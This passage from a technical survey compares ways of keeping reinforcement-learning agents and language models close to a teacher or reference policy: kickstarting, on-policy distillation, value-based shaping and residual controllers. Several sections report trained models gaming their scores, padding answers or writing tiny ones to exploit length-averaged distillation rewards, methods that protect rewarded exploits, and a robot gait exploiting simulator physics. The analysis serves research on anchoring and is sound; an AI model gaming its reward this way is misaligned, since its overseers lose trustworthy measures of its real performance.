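A student that only copies also copies mistakes. In another of their experiments, Czarnecki and colleagues spoiled the teacher's preferred action in 25% of states. The students' scores rose at first and then fell as they reproduced the errors more exactly, ending at about 2 to 4 points. Adding the environment's reward raised this to about 6.5. (Using the teacher's value estimates as well brought it to about 7, the level of the unspoiled teacher.)

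*Kickstarting* adds the reward from the start and reduces the teacher's influence as training goes on. Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the loss

$$\ell_k = \ell_{\mathrm{RL}} + \lambda_k\,H(\pi_T\,\Vert\,\pi),$$

where ℓ_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss and λ_k is the prior weight at training step k. The student generates the trajectories. Schmitt and colleagues wanted λ_k to reach zero eventually, so that the student would end up acting purely to maximise its own reward.

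They tested this on DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in 3D worlds, including maze navigation, foraging and laser tag. A score of 100 means human performance on every task. The teacher was a small, already trained network, and the student was a much larger one.

| Training | Score at 1 billion frames | Score at 10 billion frames |
|---|---|---|
| Small agent from scratch (the teacher) | 21.6 | 39.7 |
| Large agent from scratch | 31.1 | 51.9 |
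| λ constant at 1 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| λ constant at 2 | 39.6 | 40.8 |
| λ from 1 to 0 by 1 billion frames | 41.3 | 59.4 |
| λ from 1 to 0 by 2 billion frames | 40.1 | 60.8 |
| λ from 1 to 0 by 4 billion frames | 39.9 | 53.1 |
| λ from 2 to 0 by 1 billion frames | 40.7 | 60.5 |
| λ from 2 to 0 by 2 billion frames | 40.0 | 51.5 |
| λ from 2 to 0 by 4 billion frames | 39.2 | 50.3 |
| λ tuned automatically | 39.4 | 56.9 |

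After 1 billion frames, every kickstarted student had reached about the level that took the teacher 10 billion frames. A constant weight then held students near that level. Over the next 9 billion frames, the student with λ = 1 gained 1.2 points, while the large agent without a teacher gained 20.8 and overtook it. The best results came from removing the weight early.

How quickly the weight fell also mattered. Two of the slower schedules ended slightly below training from scratch, although even the slowest left 6 billion frames without a teacher. Copying for a long time might make a student worse at learning from reward later, but differences of a point or two could easily be chance.

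Schmitt and colleagues wanted speed and high scores, so for them the plateau was a failure. If the goal were to keep the agent close to its teacher, the plateau would be weak evidence of success, since two agents can reach the same score by behaving quite differently.

The automatic tuning ties the teacher's influence directly to reward. It trains a population of agents, copies the settings of the high scorers and varies them at random. With a separate expert teacher for each task, the student scored 73.8, compared with 56.9 with one small teacher. One expert had failed to learn its task, laser tag against a single opponent, and the tuning quickly reduced that expert's weight to zero. The student still mastered the task by applying what it had learned from the expert on the three-opponent version. This is a sensible way to discard a bad teacher, but it would also discard a cautious teacher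 if caution lowered the score.

The Adaptive Agents Team at DeepMind (2023) later followed the same pattern in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. They used a teacher with 23 million parameters to kickstart a student with 265 million, and removed the distillation loss after the first four billion steps.

### On-policy distillation of language models

In 2025 and 2026, student-driven distillation became a common late stage in training language models, under the name *on-policy distillation*. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a report from an American AI company, describes a simple version. The student writes an answer, and the teacher calculates the probability it would have given to each token. The token y_t, following the text c_t, then gets the score

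$$A_t = \log\pi_T(y_t|c_t) - \log\pi(y_t|c_t),$$

and training treats this score as an advantage. If the teacher drops back half the time and the student 10% of the time, dropping back scores +1.6 and following scores −0.6. The student's average score is −0.37, which is minus KL(π‖π_T). This is the K1 estimator from the previous section, with the teacher as the reference and no other reward. Thinking Machines points out that code with a KL penalty needs only one changed line, to swap the reference model for the teacher.

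On-policy distillation is appealing because it scores every token, whereas reinforcement learning on a mathematics problem may give a single mark for the whole answer. Thinking Machines cites results from the developers of Qwen3, a family of open models. Their model initially scored 55.0% on a mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation from the same starting point raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. In Thinking Machines' own test, about 150 steps of on-policy distillation took an 8-billion-parameter model from 60% to 70%, using between a ninth and a thirtieth of the estimated compute for training on more teacher-written answers instead.

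Thinking Machines also trained a model by reinforcement learning and then distilled that model back into the original, which matched its performance in 7 to 10 times fewer steps than reinforcement learning had taken. Reinforcement learning still had to come first, to discover the strategy that distillation then copied.

Fu, Huang and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models whose developers report using on-policy distillation or something close to it. Many developers now use it to merge specialist models into one. For its V4 models, DeepSeek trained separate experts with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then merged them this way. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists with the distillation divergence as the entire objective. *Motif 3* (2026) describes merging seven without environment reward or the usual penalty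 for moving away from a reference model. In these runs only the teachers serve as a reference for the student, so it could become more trustworthy than they are only by accident.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a student model that learns safety from a teacher. Its developers trained one expert teacher for reasoning and agentic tasks (acting through tools over many steps) and another for helpfulness, safety and conversation. Only one expert scores each of the student's attempts, depending mainly on the type of task. When the agentic expert scores an attempt, the safety expert contributes nothing, so the student has to learn safe conduct in agentic work from the agentic expert or carry it over from other tasks.

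Distillation is closest to anchoring when the teacher is an earlier version of the student. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of internal company documents and general chat. Its score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its score on an instruction-following test fell from 85% to 79%. Thinking Machines then distilled from the original Qwen3-8B on chat prompts unrelated to the documents, which brought the instruction-following score back to 83%, and the document score rose to 41%. According to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), NVIDIA similarly used an earlier checkpoint as the teacher for Nemotron 3 Ultra in areas that none of its specialist models covered.

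This is good evidence that distillation can restore a behaviour that training has damaged. However, the developers knew about this behaviour and had prompts for it. Distillation might not restore a behaviour as well if nobody had thought to test for it.

### When the teacher's score misleads

The token score treats the preceding text as fixed, so it has the same omission that Czarnecki and colleagues identified. Song and Zheng describe two counterexamples. In one, the teacher earns more reward than the student, yet a step towards the teacher lowers the student's reward. In the other, the token-level update gives no credit to an early decision whose effects appear only later.

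Crediting each token with all later scores restores the missing term but adds noise. In one study that Song and Zheng review, full credit produced much larger gradients and quickly made the student's output less random, and partial credit worked better. Thinking Machines found no benefit from crediting tokens with later scores and left those scores out.

A teacher may also reinforce the student's errors. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) took answers in which a student had begun repeating itself, cut them off 200 tokens into the repetition, and had the teacher, Qwen3-8B, continue them. The teacher continued the repetition in 93% of cases. Even a model that would rarely start repeating itself assigns high probability to further repetition once it has begun, so the student gets good scores for continuing. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) reports a related failure when training only on problems that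 the student got wrong. The student's divergence from the teacher fell during training, but so did its accuracy on new problems.

Both results are evidence against treating a low divergence as proof of good behaviour. Thinking Machines calls the teacher's score "unhackable", arguing that a low divergence always means behaviour that is probable under the teacher. This is true of each token given the text before it, but it doesn't imply that the teacher would have produced the whole answer.

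Students have also raised their scores through length alone. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) traces this to averaging the score over an answer's tokens. Suppose a 20-token answer has a total score of −4, an average of −0.2. If the student adds 180 tokens that the teacher finds as probable as the student does, the average improves to −0.02 even though the answer is no better. One student padded its answers until they hit the length limit without reaching a conclusion. Another learned to write extremely short, safe answers that the teacher scored highly.

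Scoring only the sampled tokens causes a different problem when the student starts far from the teacher. A low score makes a token less likely but doesn't identify a better one. Song and Zheng explain that the update then mostly favours tokens that were already likely, so a token that the teacher prefers but the student almost never writes gains little probability. This is one reason developers usually train the student on written examples first.

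Distillation can also reduce diversity, at least when a model teaches itself. Nicolicioiu and colleagues compared self-distillation from correct answers with GRPO on science questions.

| Model and training | Correct on one attempt | At least one correct in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B, GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B, self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% |

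Self-distillation did better on a single attempt but gained much less from extra attempts. A teacher that has just seen one correct answer gives higher scores to answers that resemble it, so the most common solution crowds out others that are equally correct. In a separate path-finding task, showing the teacher more varied answers did not help. This kind of self-distillation therefore doesn't protect equally rewarded actions the way a KL penalty does. Nicolicioiu and colleagues didn't test separate teachers that see no answer, which may crowd out fewer correct solutions.

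### Bringing reward back in

Ardywibowo, Dalal and Jiao (2026), in *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are*, worked out when copying a teacher also raises the student's reward. It is enough that

$$\pi_T(a|s) \propto \pi(a|s)\,e^{A(s,a)/\beta},$$

where A is the student's own advantage. This is the same formula as the optimum under a KL penalty, with the current student as the reference. The ideal teacher for raising reward is thus a slightly improved version of the student, and it has to change as the student changes. A trusted policy chosen in advance will generally not fit the formula, so pulling a student towards it and raising the student's reward are separate aims that can conflict.

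Ardywibowo and colleagues also measured the conflict. On a test of command-line tasks, the starting model had a success rate of 5.2%. Self-distillation from a teacher that had private information about the correct solution reduced the rate to 2.8%. Reinforcement learning alone raised it to 8.3%, and a method that trained the teacher alongside the student and added the student's own reward raised it to 11.0%. They ran each method only once on this test, but the combined method also had the highest average on three other tests.

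Other researchers decide case by case when to train the student to match the teacher. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) drops an attempt from the distillation loss if it succeeds but the teacher assigns it low probability, or if it fails but the teacher assigns it high probability. This protects useful discoveries, but if the reward is flawed it also protects exploits, because the method cannot distinguish a rewarded exploit from a real success that the teacher was unlikely to produce.

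*ATOD* (2026) applies a schedule much like kickstarting's to language-model agents. The weight on the teacher falls linearly while the weight on reward rises, because a student that only imitates may inherit the teacher's mistakes and can't easily outperform it. Unlike in the best schedules of Schmitt and colleagues, the teacher's weight can stop at a small positive value, which is meant to prevent severe drift while leaving room for improvement. The two constant weights Schmitt and colleagues tested on DMLab-30 were too large to show whether a small one would have limited drift and still allowed improvement.

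A student can also exceed its teacher with no environment reward. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) treats the log ratio between the teacher and a reference policy as a reward, and multiplies it by a factor k. With a KL penalty of weight 1 towards the reference, the optimum is proportional to π0 · (π_T/π0)^k, which is the teacher itself when k = 1. If the reference drops back 10% of the time and the teacher 50%, then k = 2 gives a student that drops back 90% of the time. The method improved on ordinary distillation in mathematics and programming, but Song and Zheng report that large values of k came with worse performance and longer answers. Setting k above 1 exaggerates every difference between the teacher and the reference, including unwanted ones.

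## Learning from a teacher's value and advantage estimates

Distillation uses only a teacher's action probabilities. A teacher trained by reinforcement learning often comes with a second network that estimates V_T(s), the return the teacher would earn from state s. A student can learn from these values without copying the teacher's actions.

Suppose the student takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. Define

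$$\delta = r + \gamma V_T(s') - V_T(s).$$

The first two terms are the reward the student has just received plus the teacher's expected return from the new state. Their sum averages to Q_T(s,a) over the states that action a might lead to. So δ averages to Q_T(s,a) − V_T(s), which is the teacher's advantage, A_T(s,a).

If the teacher is the car that drops back 10% of the time, V_T = 2.2. Following then gives δ = 1 + 1 − 2.2 = −0.2, and dropping back gives δ = 0 + 4 − 2.2 = 1.8, the same advantages as before. If the gap were open only 80% of the time, and worth 5 when open and 0 when closed, dropping back once would give a δ of either 2.8 or −2.2, but the average would still be 1.8.

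When a language model generates text, the current text and the chosen token fully determine the next state, and the reward usually arrives only at the end. The advantage of a reasoning step is then V(next) − V(current). *Can We Trust the Teacher?* (2026) uses this form with the student's own values. If a step lowers the chance of a correct final answer from 60% to 45%, its advantage is −0.15.

### A student's gain over its teacher

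Now add up δ over a whole episode, discounting as usual. The value of each new state is added at one step and subtracted at the next, so everything cancels except the rewards and the value of the first state. Averaging over the student's episodes gives

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t A_T(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The student's gain over the teacher is the sum of the teacher's advantages along the student's path. This is the performance difference lemma, usually credited to Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002). A student that drops back half the time earns 3 on average, 0.8 more than the teacher, and the advantages give the same figure: 0.5 × (−0.2) + 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.8.

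The sum can be positive even when some of its terms are negative. For example, a clumsy teacher might always follow, for a return of 2. If it did drop back, it would change lanes only a quarter of the time, earning 4 when it did and 0 otherwise. Having dropped back is therefore worth 1 to this teacher, and the advantage of dropping back is 0 + 1 − 2 = −1. A student that drops back and then always changes lanes loses 1 at the first step and gains 4 − 1 = 3 at the second. Its return is 2 higher than the teacher's, even though its first step looks like a mistake by the teacher's values.

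### Shaping, bootstrapping and gating

*Shaping* trains the student to maximise the sum of δ, instead of r, over the rest of the episode. This sum equals the ordinary return minus V_T of the first state. The student can't change its first state, so the best policy doesn't change. With the clumsy teacher, a shaped student can still learn to drop back and earn 4.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved this for any function of the state, called a potential, not only for a teacher's values. The proof holds even if the potential is inaccurate. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) sets out two conditions for the result: the shaping term must use the same discount factor as the return, and the potential must be zero once the episode has ended. If the code left the potential at 4 when an episode ended just after the car dropped back, the student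 would collect those 4 points without changing lanes.

Sources disagree about whether the standard guarantee for potential-based shaping holds when the potential changes during training. *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that it no longer applies directly, while *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on a proof that it still holds. The shaping terms cancel as long as the number subtracted on leaving a state is the one added on entering it, so whether the guarantee holds probably depends on how the code records the potential.

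*Bootstrapping* uses V_T for everything after the next step. A standard actor-critic algorithm makes an action more or less likely according to r + γV(s′), where V estimates the student's own future return. Replacing V with V_T means judging each action as if the teacher would take over afterwards. With the 90/10 teacher, dropping back scores 4 and following scores 2, so the student learns to drop back every time and beats its teacher. With the clumsy teacher, dropping back scores 1 and following scores 2, so the student always follows and only matches its teacher. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that, in finite environments with exact values, the student ends up at least as good as the teacher, though it may do no better.

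Shaping and bootstrapping use nearly the same number at each step but differ in how many steps the student adds up. Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, studied the cases in between, where the student adds up δ over k steps. Bootstrapping is the case k = 1, and ordinary reinforcement learning with shaping is the case where k covers the whole episode. If V_T is off by ε from the best achievable values, the one-step student can fall short of the best policy by an amount of order εγ/(1 − γ). For k steps, the shortfall is at most of order εγᵏ/(1 − γᵏ). With γ = 0.9, these amounts are 9ε for one step and about 0.5ε for ten, ignoring constant factors.

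In experiments with simulated robots, Sun and colleagues estimated the values from recorded demonstrations, which covered only a small part of what the robots could do. Students that looked one step ahead learned very little, and students needed a k of about 20–30% of the episode to get good results. Shaping over the full episode also did better than the same algorithm without a teacher, so even rough values sped up learning.

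*Gating* goes back to copying, but only in states where the teacher would do better than the student. The loss is

$$\ell(s) = H(\pi_T\,\Vert\,\pi)\cdot\mathbf{1}\left[V_T(s) > V_\pi(s)\right],$$

where the last factor is 1 if the teacher's value is higher and 0 otherwise. A student that drops back 1% of the time has a value of 2.02, below the 90/10 teacher's 2.2, so it copies. Once it drops back 10% of the time, the values are equal and the copying stops. Any further improvement has to come from the environment's reward.

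When Czarnecki and colleagues corrupted a quarter of the teacher's choices, this gate raised the score from about 6.5 to about 7. Bootstrapping from the teacher's values beat plain copying but also levelled off early. The gate's gain depended on good value estimates, which the researchers got by sampling 100 episodes in a small maze. Such estimates would be harder to get for a large agent. The gate also removes the teacher's influence wherever the student earns more reward, whether or not the student earned that reward properly.

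In a second test, the student started in the middle of a corridor with a reward of +1 at the right end and −1 at the left. With a teacher that always went right, copying reached the best score very quickly. Shaping was much slower, though still faster than learning without a teacher. Czarnecki and colleagues then substituted a hostile teacher that always went left. Every method that copied its policy failed, and so did bootstrapping, but the shaped student still learned to go right. The paper calls the hostile teacher's value function adversarial but also says it was set equal to the good teacher's, so it is unclear how misleading the values were. In theory, shaping from the worst possible teacher does not change which policy is best, but it slows learning a lot because every action except the worst one brings an immediate penalty.

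### Deciding when to follow a language-model teacher

Language-model teachers rarely come with a value function. Developers usually have the teacher's probability for each token and a score from a *verifier*, a program that checks the final answer. Three papers from October 2026 combine the two. They start from a weakness of A_T, which assumes that the teacher will finish the task. For example, dropping back is worth 4 only if the driver can then change lanes, so it is worth nothing to a student who can't.

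In *When to Follow the Teacher*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) measured how often a teacher's advice helps. They took 512 answers that a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, gave to reasoning problems, and found the token in each where a stronger model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, disagreed most. They replaced it with the token the stronger model ranked highest and let the small model finish the answer. This turned 9.6% of the answers from wrong to right and 9.8% from right to wrong, so the stronger model's advice brought no net benefit. Part of both figures is probably noise, because changing any token can flip an answer by chance.

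Their method, advantage-based on-policy distillation, weights each of the teacher's actions by the student's own advantage:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_T(\cdot|s)}\left[A_\pi(s,a)\,\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\right].$$

Here π is the student that generated the answers and π_θ is the version the update changes. Setting the advantage to 1 everywhere gives ordinary distillation. For a small step of size η, the new probabilities are proportional to π + ηπ_T under ordinary distillation and to π + ηπ_T·A_π under the new method.

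Suppose the teacher drops back half the time and the student 10% of the time, but the student can't change lanes, so it earns 0 after dropping back and 2 after following. Its average return is 1.8, and its advantages are +0.2 for following and −1.8 for dropping back. With η = 0.1, ordinary distillation makes the student drop back more often, 13.6% of the time, and lowers its return to 1.73. With the weighted update, the student drops back 1.1% of the time and its return rises to 1.98.

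Sabbaghi and colleagues use the advantage-sum identity, with the student in the teacher's place, to prove that a small enough exact step of this kind never lowers the expected reward. Ordinary distillation can lower it even when the teacher earns more overall. Even with a separate reward term, they can construct a two-step task for any fixed weight on the distillation loss where the combined update makes the student worse.

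Measuring the advantages directly would mean finishing each answer many times from every token. Sabbaghi and colleagues instead use each answer's reward R and the average reward b of the student's other answers to the same question. Each token a_t then contributes

$$(R-b)\left[\frac{\pi_T(a_t|s_t)}{\pi(a_t|s_t)}\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t) - \sum_a \pi_T(a|s_t)\log\pi_\theta(a|s_t)\right].$$

After a success, this reinforces the student's own tokens, most strongly where the teacher agrees, and makes the teacher's alternatives less likely. After a failure, it does the reverse. Capping the ratio at 4 keeps rare tokens from dominating.

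| Training | AIME 2024, 1.7B student, separate 4B teacher | AIME 2024, 8B student teaching itself |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 27.5% |
| GRPO (reward only) | 22.3% | 30.6% |
| Ordinary distillation | 32.1% | 41.7% |
| Advantage-based distillation | 35.0% | 52.1% |

AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition with only 30 problems, but the method also came first on most of the other tests. However, ordinary distillation was slightly better on a harder mathematics test and on programming in several languages, and on one biology test a 4-billion-parameter student scored lower after training than before (32% against 36%).

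With this method, the teacher does little to restrain the student. If the teacher is identical to the student, the formula becomes the ordinary policy gradient. If the teacher rarely uses an exploit, the student learns it slowly, but each exact update raises the reward until no action the teacher ever takes has any advantage left. The method blocks only actions to which the teacher gives zero probability.

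### Training the teacher to suit the student

Ardywibowo and colleagues leave the distillation update alone and change the teacher. They call a teacher *reward-consistent* if a distillation step moves the student in the same direction as its own reward gradient. This holds exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t\left(\log\frac{\pi_T(a_t|s_t)}{\pi(a_t|s_t)} - \frac{A_\pi(s_t,a_t)}{\beta}\right)\nabla\log\pi(a_t|s_t)\right] = 0$$

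for some positive β. The simplest way to meet the condition is the teacher described in the previous section, π_T ∝ π·exp(A_π/β).

In practice, one network plays both roles. As the teacher, it sees the question and private information, such as a worked solution, and learns to maximise reward with a KL penalty for moving away from the student. As the student, it sees only the question and learns from the teacher's token scores. On the MATH benchmark, a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 72.1%, against 68.4% for GRPO and 61.2% for self-distillation without the teacher training. It reached GRPO's accuracy with one-thirteenth as many generated tokens, although the student's own answers received no reward. On AppWorld, where a model operates simulated apps, the same method scored 51.9%, below GRPO's 62.2%. Adding reward for the student's own attempts raised the score to 72.1%.

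The proof assumes an ideal teacher and a fixed student, but in the experiments the teacher learns from its own returns and shares its parameters with the student. Ardywibowo and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee therefore does not cover the joint update. The KL penalty may also fail to anchor the student to the original model, because it pulls the teacher towards the student. The two can move away from the original model together while the divergence between them stays small.

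### Limiting the teacher to a bounded correction

Ordinary on-policy distillation scores a token by the log of the teacher's probability over the student's, which has no lower limit. If the student writes a token 10% of the time and the teacher would write it once in a million, the score is −11.5. Chen and Pang (2026), in *Residual Advantage*, use the plain difference in probability, d(a) = π_T(a|s) − π(a|s), and subtract its average over the student's choices:

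$$A^d(a) = d(a) - \sum_v \pi(v|s)\,d(v).$$

This always lies between −0.5 and 2. If the token above had only one alternative, A^d would be about −0.18. If the teacher drops back half the time and the student does so 10% of the time, A^d is +0.72 for dropping back and −0.08 for following.

The teacher's part is then added to the verifier's advantage A^V, which is the same for every token in an answer:

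$$A_t = A^V + \lambda\left(A^d_t - \overline{A^d}\right),$$

where the bar denotes the average over the answer. Subtracting that average keeps the mean score of the whole answer at A^V, so the teacher only moves credit between tokens. (On a single token it can still outweigh the verifier, especially at the λ of 10 that Chen and Pang used.)

They trained two Qwen3 base models on about 17,000 mathematics problems with Qwen3-8B as the teacher. They added the correction to GRPO and to REINFORCE++, a related algorithm that compares answers across the whole batch. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests, over three training runs.

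| Training | 1.7B student | 4B student |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 27.5% | 34.6% |
| REINFORCE++ | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| REINFORCE++ with the correction | 29.3% | 37.1% |
| GRPO | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| GRPO with the correction | 29.9% | 37.6% |

The correction improved all 24 averages that Chen and Pang compared, which included separate results for each test and the rate at which at least one of eight attempts succeeded. With the log ratio in place of the probability difference, the smaller student's best score under REINFORCE++ was 28.0%. Also training the student directly on the teacher's most likely token wherever the two disagreed lowered accuracy by about 2 points. Training the teacher on student attempts improved the students' scores by another 1.0 to 1.5 points, although it made the teacher slightly worse at solving problems.

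The correction is small where the student is confident. At the start of training, the student gave at least 90% probability to 61% of tokens, and these received under 1% of the guidance. Chen and Pang see this as a strength because it leaves room for exploration, but it would be a weakness in a method meant to keep the student close to a trusted reference, since bad habits the student had become confident in would get almost no correction.

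*Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (Shi, Ermon and colleagues, November 2026) lets the reward determine even the direction of the teacher's influence. For several answers to one question, it calculates the correlation c between the verifier's marks and how much more probable each answer is under the teacher than under a reference model. The student's target is then proportional to π0 · (π_T/π0)^k, as in *Learning beyond Teacher*, but with k = 1 + λc, which can be negative when λ is above 1. In the earlier example, where the reference drops back 10% of the time and the teacher 50%, the target is 10% at k = 0 and about 1% at k = −1. The method beat other forms of on-policy distillation across eight mathematics benchmarks. But when the teacher's preferences and the reward conflict, it moves the student away from the teacher, whereas an anchor should keep the student close.

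Higher test scores are also weak evidence that a student has learned its teacher's judgement. In *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026), giving selected tokens a fixed advantage of −0.5, with no teacher, steadily improved Qwen3-1.7B's score on AIME 2024. A fixed advantage of +0.2 shrank its answers to almost nothing within 40 steps.

### Why shaping does not anchor

Shaping has the strongest guarantee of these methods, but it guarantees that the optimal policy stays the same, which doesn't keep the agent close to the reference. In the earlier example with three actions, C has a reward of 1 and might be a way of cheating. Shaping with the reference's value subtracts about 0.02 from all three rewards, so C is still the best action, at 0.98. A KL penalty with β = 0.2 would hold the probability of choosing C to 11%.

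Using a teacher's value estimates as the potential for shaping rewards affects where learning starts. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora) proves that, for several common algorithms, a learner with potential-based shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner that has no shaping rewards but takes its initial Q-values from the potential. A good teacher therefore gives the student better initial estimates, which experience then overwrites.

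Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, adding a difference in potentials is the only change sure to preserve the best policy in every environment. Kwon, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a bonus of log π_T(a|s) isn't a difference in potentials, because it depends on the action and doesn't cancel over an episode. A KL penalty contains the same kind of term, β log π0(a|s), which allows it to hold a learner near the reference.

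To avoid that effect, Kwon and colleagues used a larger teacher's values for shaping when they trained small language models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They report better results across several benchmarks and that the best policy is preserved. However, their loss compares the totals for two answers to the same prompt. If the value at the end of each answer were zero, as the guarantee requires, the shaping terms would drop out of the comparison and the teacher would contribute nothing. The improvement therefore seems to come from nonzero end values, which can change the best policy.

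Shaping can be combined with a KL penalty. Shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same constant, so it doesn't change which policy is best under the penalty. An engineer could use a teacher's values for shaping to speed up learning, but only the penalty would keep the agent close to the reference policy.

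## Residual policies and blended controllers, compared with distillation

Penalties, distillation and shaping all use the prior during training to produce a single network that can run without it. Robotics researchers often keep the prior, a working controller, running during both training and use, and train a network to adjust its commands. This suits robots because their commands are usually numbers, such as a speed or a motor torque, which engineers can add or average. Two of a language model's tokens can't be averaged in a comparable way.

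### Adding a learned correction

Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Policy Learning*, trained a network f_θ whose output the robot adds to the command of a fixed controller:

$$\pi_\theta(s) = \pi_0(s) + f_\theta(s).$$

Here π0(s) is the controller's command in state s, not a set of probabilities. The controller never changes, so the gradient of the combined command with respect to θ is the gradient of f_θ. The method therefore works with any controller, even one made of if-then rules that has no gradient. During training, the controller acts as part of the environment, so a correction a in state s has the same effect as the command π0(s) + a. Any standard algorithm for continuous actions can then learn the correction.

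Silver and colleagues set the network's last layer to zero, so that the combined policy starts as an exact copy of the controller. Even if the controller is perfect, training may make the policy worse, because the algorithm improves the policy using a *critic*, a second network that estimates the value of each command, and an untrained critic gives bad estimates. Silver and colleagues trained the critic alone for a while before letting the correction change, but performance still dropped early in training before it recovered.

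The method was tested on six simulated tasks for robot arms. In the first five, the arm has to bring an object to a target and is rewarded only when the object is there.

| Task | Flaw in the controller | Controller alone | With the correction | Learning from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block | Plans with coarse actions and a short search | About 50% | About 100% | About 100%, but much slower |
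| Push a slippery block | Designed for over five times the friction | 45% | 100% | 100% |
| Pick and place | Badly calibrated, so it oscillates | 50% | 100% | 100%, with nearly 10 times the data |
| Drag a block with a hook | Sensitive to noise in the sensors | 15% | 80% | Fails |
| Drag varied objects over bumps | Designed for a plain block on a flat table | 55% | Just under 80% | Fails |

In the sixth task, a controller plans how an arm should push a cylinder, using a learned model of the arm's physics. The correction improved on that controller and matched learning from scratch while using less data.

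Part of the benefit could come simply from training on the controller's actions, which reach the reward often enough for the learner to pick up useful behaviour. To test this, Silver and colleagues let the controller act some of the time during training but left it out of the learned policy. On the first pushing task, this version did almost as well as the residual policy. On the hard tasks, keeping the controller in the policy mattered. Without it, the learned policy had barely begun to succeed on the noisy hook task after 5 million steps, and on the bumpy one it ended only slightly above the controller.

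### How far a correction can go

Starting the correction at zero does not keep a residual policy close to its controller. If the controller commands a speed of 0.6, a correction of −0.6 stops the robot and a correction of −1 sends it backwards. Silver and colleagues accept this, and when a controller is far from ideal, they treat its commands as "hints" to guide exploration.

To keep the policy close, engineers have to cap the correction. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?*, use a common form of cap,

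$$a = a_0 + \lambda\,a_{\mathrm{res}},$$

where a₀ is the existing policy's command and λ is typically about 0.1. If the network's output always lies between −1 and 1, no command can differ from the existing policy's by more than 0.1. (The factor λ isn't a cap by itself, since a network with unlimited output could make up for a small λ by producing larger numbers.) Unlike a KL penalty, a cap holds however much reward a larger departure would earn.

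Even with a cap on the correction to each command, the robot can end up far off course if the controller doesn't counteract the drift. Suppose the command is a cart's sideways speed, and the controller always commands zero. A constant correction of 0.1 metres per second then moves the cart 5 metres in 50 seconds. If the controller instead steers back towards a centre line at 1 metre per second for each metre of distance, the same correction can hold the cart only 0.1 metres off the line.

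Researchers choose the cap on the correction in different ways, and some leave it out. *SPAR* (2026) sets it by measuring how far recorded actions lie from the existing policy's, ignoring the largest gaps. *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies* (2025) limits the correction mainly for stability, especially early in training. *Incremental Residual Reinforcement Learning Toward Real-World Learning for Social Navigation* (2026), which deals with robots that move among people, adds the correction with no scaling factor.

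A tight cap also limits improvement. According to *Temporal Action Selection for Action Chunking* (2025), a weak base policy can severely restrict what residual learning achieves. This must happen whenever the best command lies beyond the cap. A cap also makes learning harder, because the critic receives a large command from the existing policy plus a tiny correction, and can hardly distinguish one correction from another. Ma and colleagues fixed this by normalising the signals inside the critic. They also trained it on 20,000 recorded steps of the existing policy, without which the hardest task, inserting a peg, failed completely. With both changes, training was about five times faster than with earlier methods. Training the critic alone beforehand, much as Silver and colleagues had done, didn't help and often slowed learning. During that phase, the bonus for random actions in Ma and colleagues'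 algorithm swamped the reward.

Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, replaced the added correction with a second network that produces the whole command. They first fine-tuned a general-purpose robot model on as little as one demonstration of a new task, after which it sometimes succeeded less than 5% of the time. The second network received the model's proposed command and at first copied it, but could later replace it, because success required actions that the fine-tuned model did not reliably produce. About six hours of practice improved the success rate of a real two-armed robot. The early copying made practice more stable, but it did not keep the robot's behaviour close to the original model's afterwards.

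The best evidence that a small correction preserves a controller's style comes from a walking robot. In *Residual MPC*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) started from a model predictive controller, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead using a physical model of the robot and carries out the first part of the plan. They trained a residual policy to add torques at the leg joints, scaled by λ = 0.1, and trained a second network from scratch with the same rewards. Both networks could follow a wider range of speeds than the controller. For the residual policy, the range grew by about 78% for forward speed, 12% for sideways speed and 9% for turning.

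The two networks produced very different gaits, though. The one trained from scratch learned to glide across the floor by tapping its feet rapidly, which exploited the simulator's physics and would probably have failed on a real robot. The residual policy took clear steps at the controller's rhythm. On a two-dimensional map of the states each policy visited, the residual policy stayed near the controller, while the other occupied a separate region. Such maps can distort distances, so they are only rough evidence of closeness. Jeon and colleagues then ran the residual policy on the real robot, in cautious tests of walking and turning.

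The learned torques mostly opposed the controller's, and just before a foot landed they pointed in almost exactly the opposite direction. The robot still kept the controller's general way of walking.

### Blending a learner with a controller

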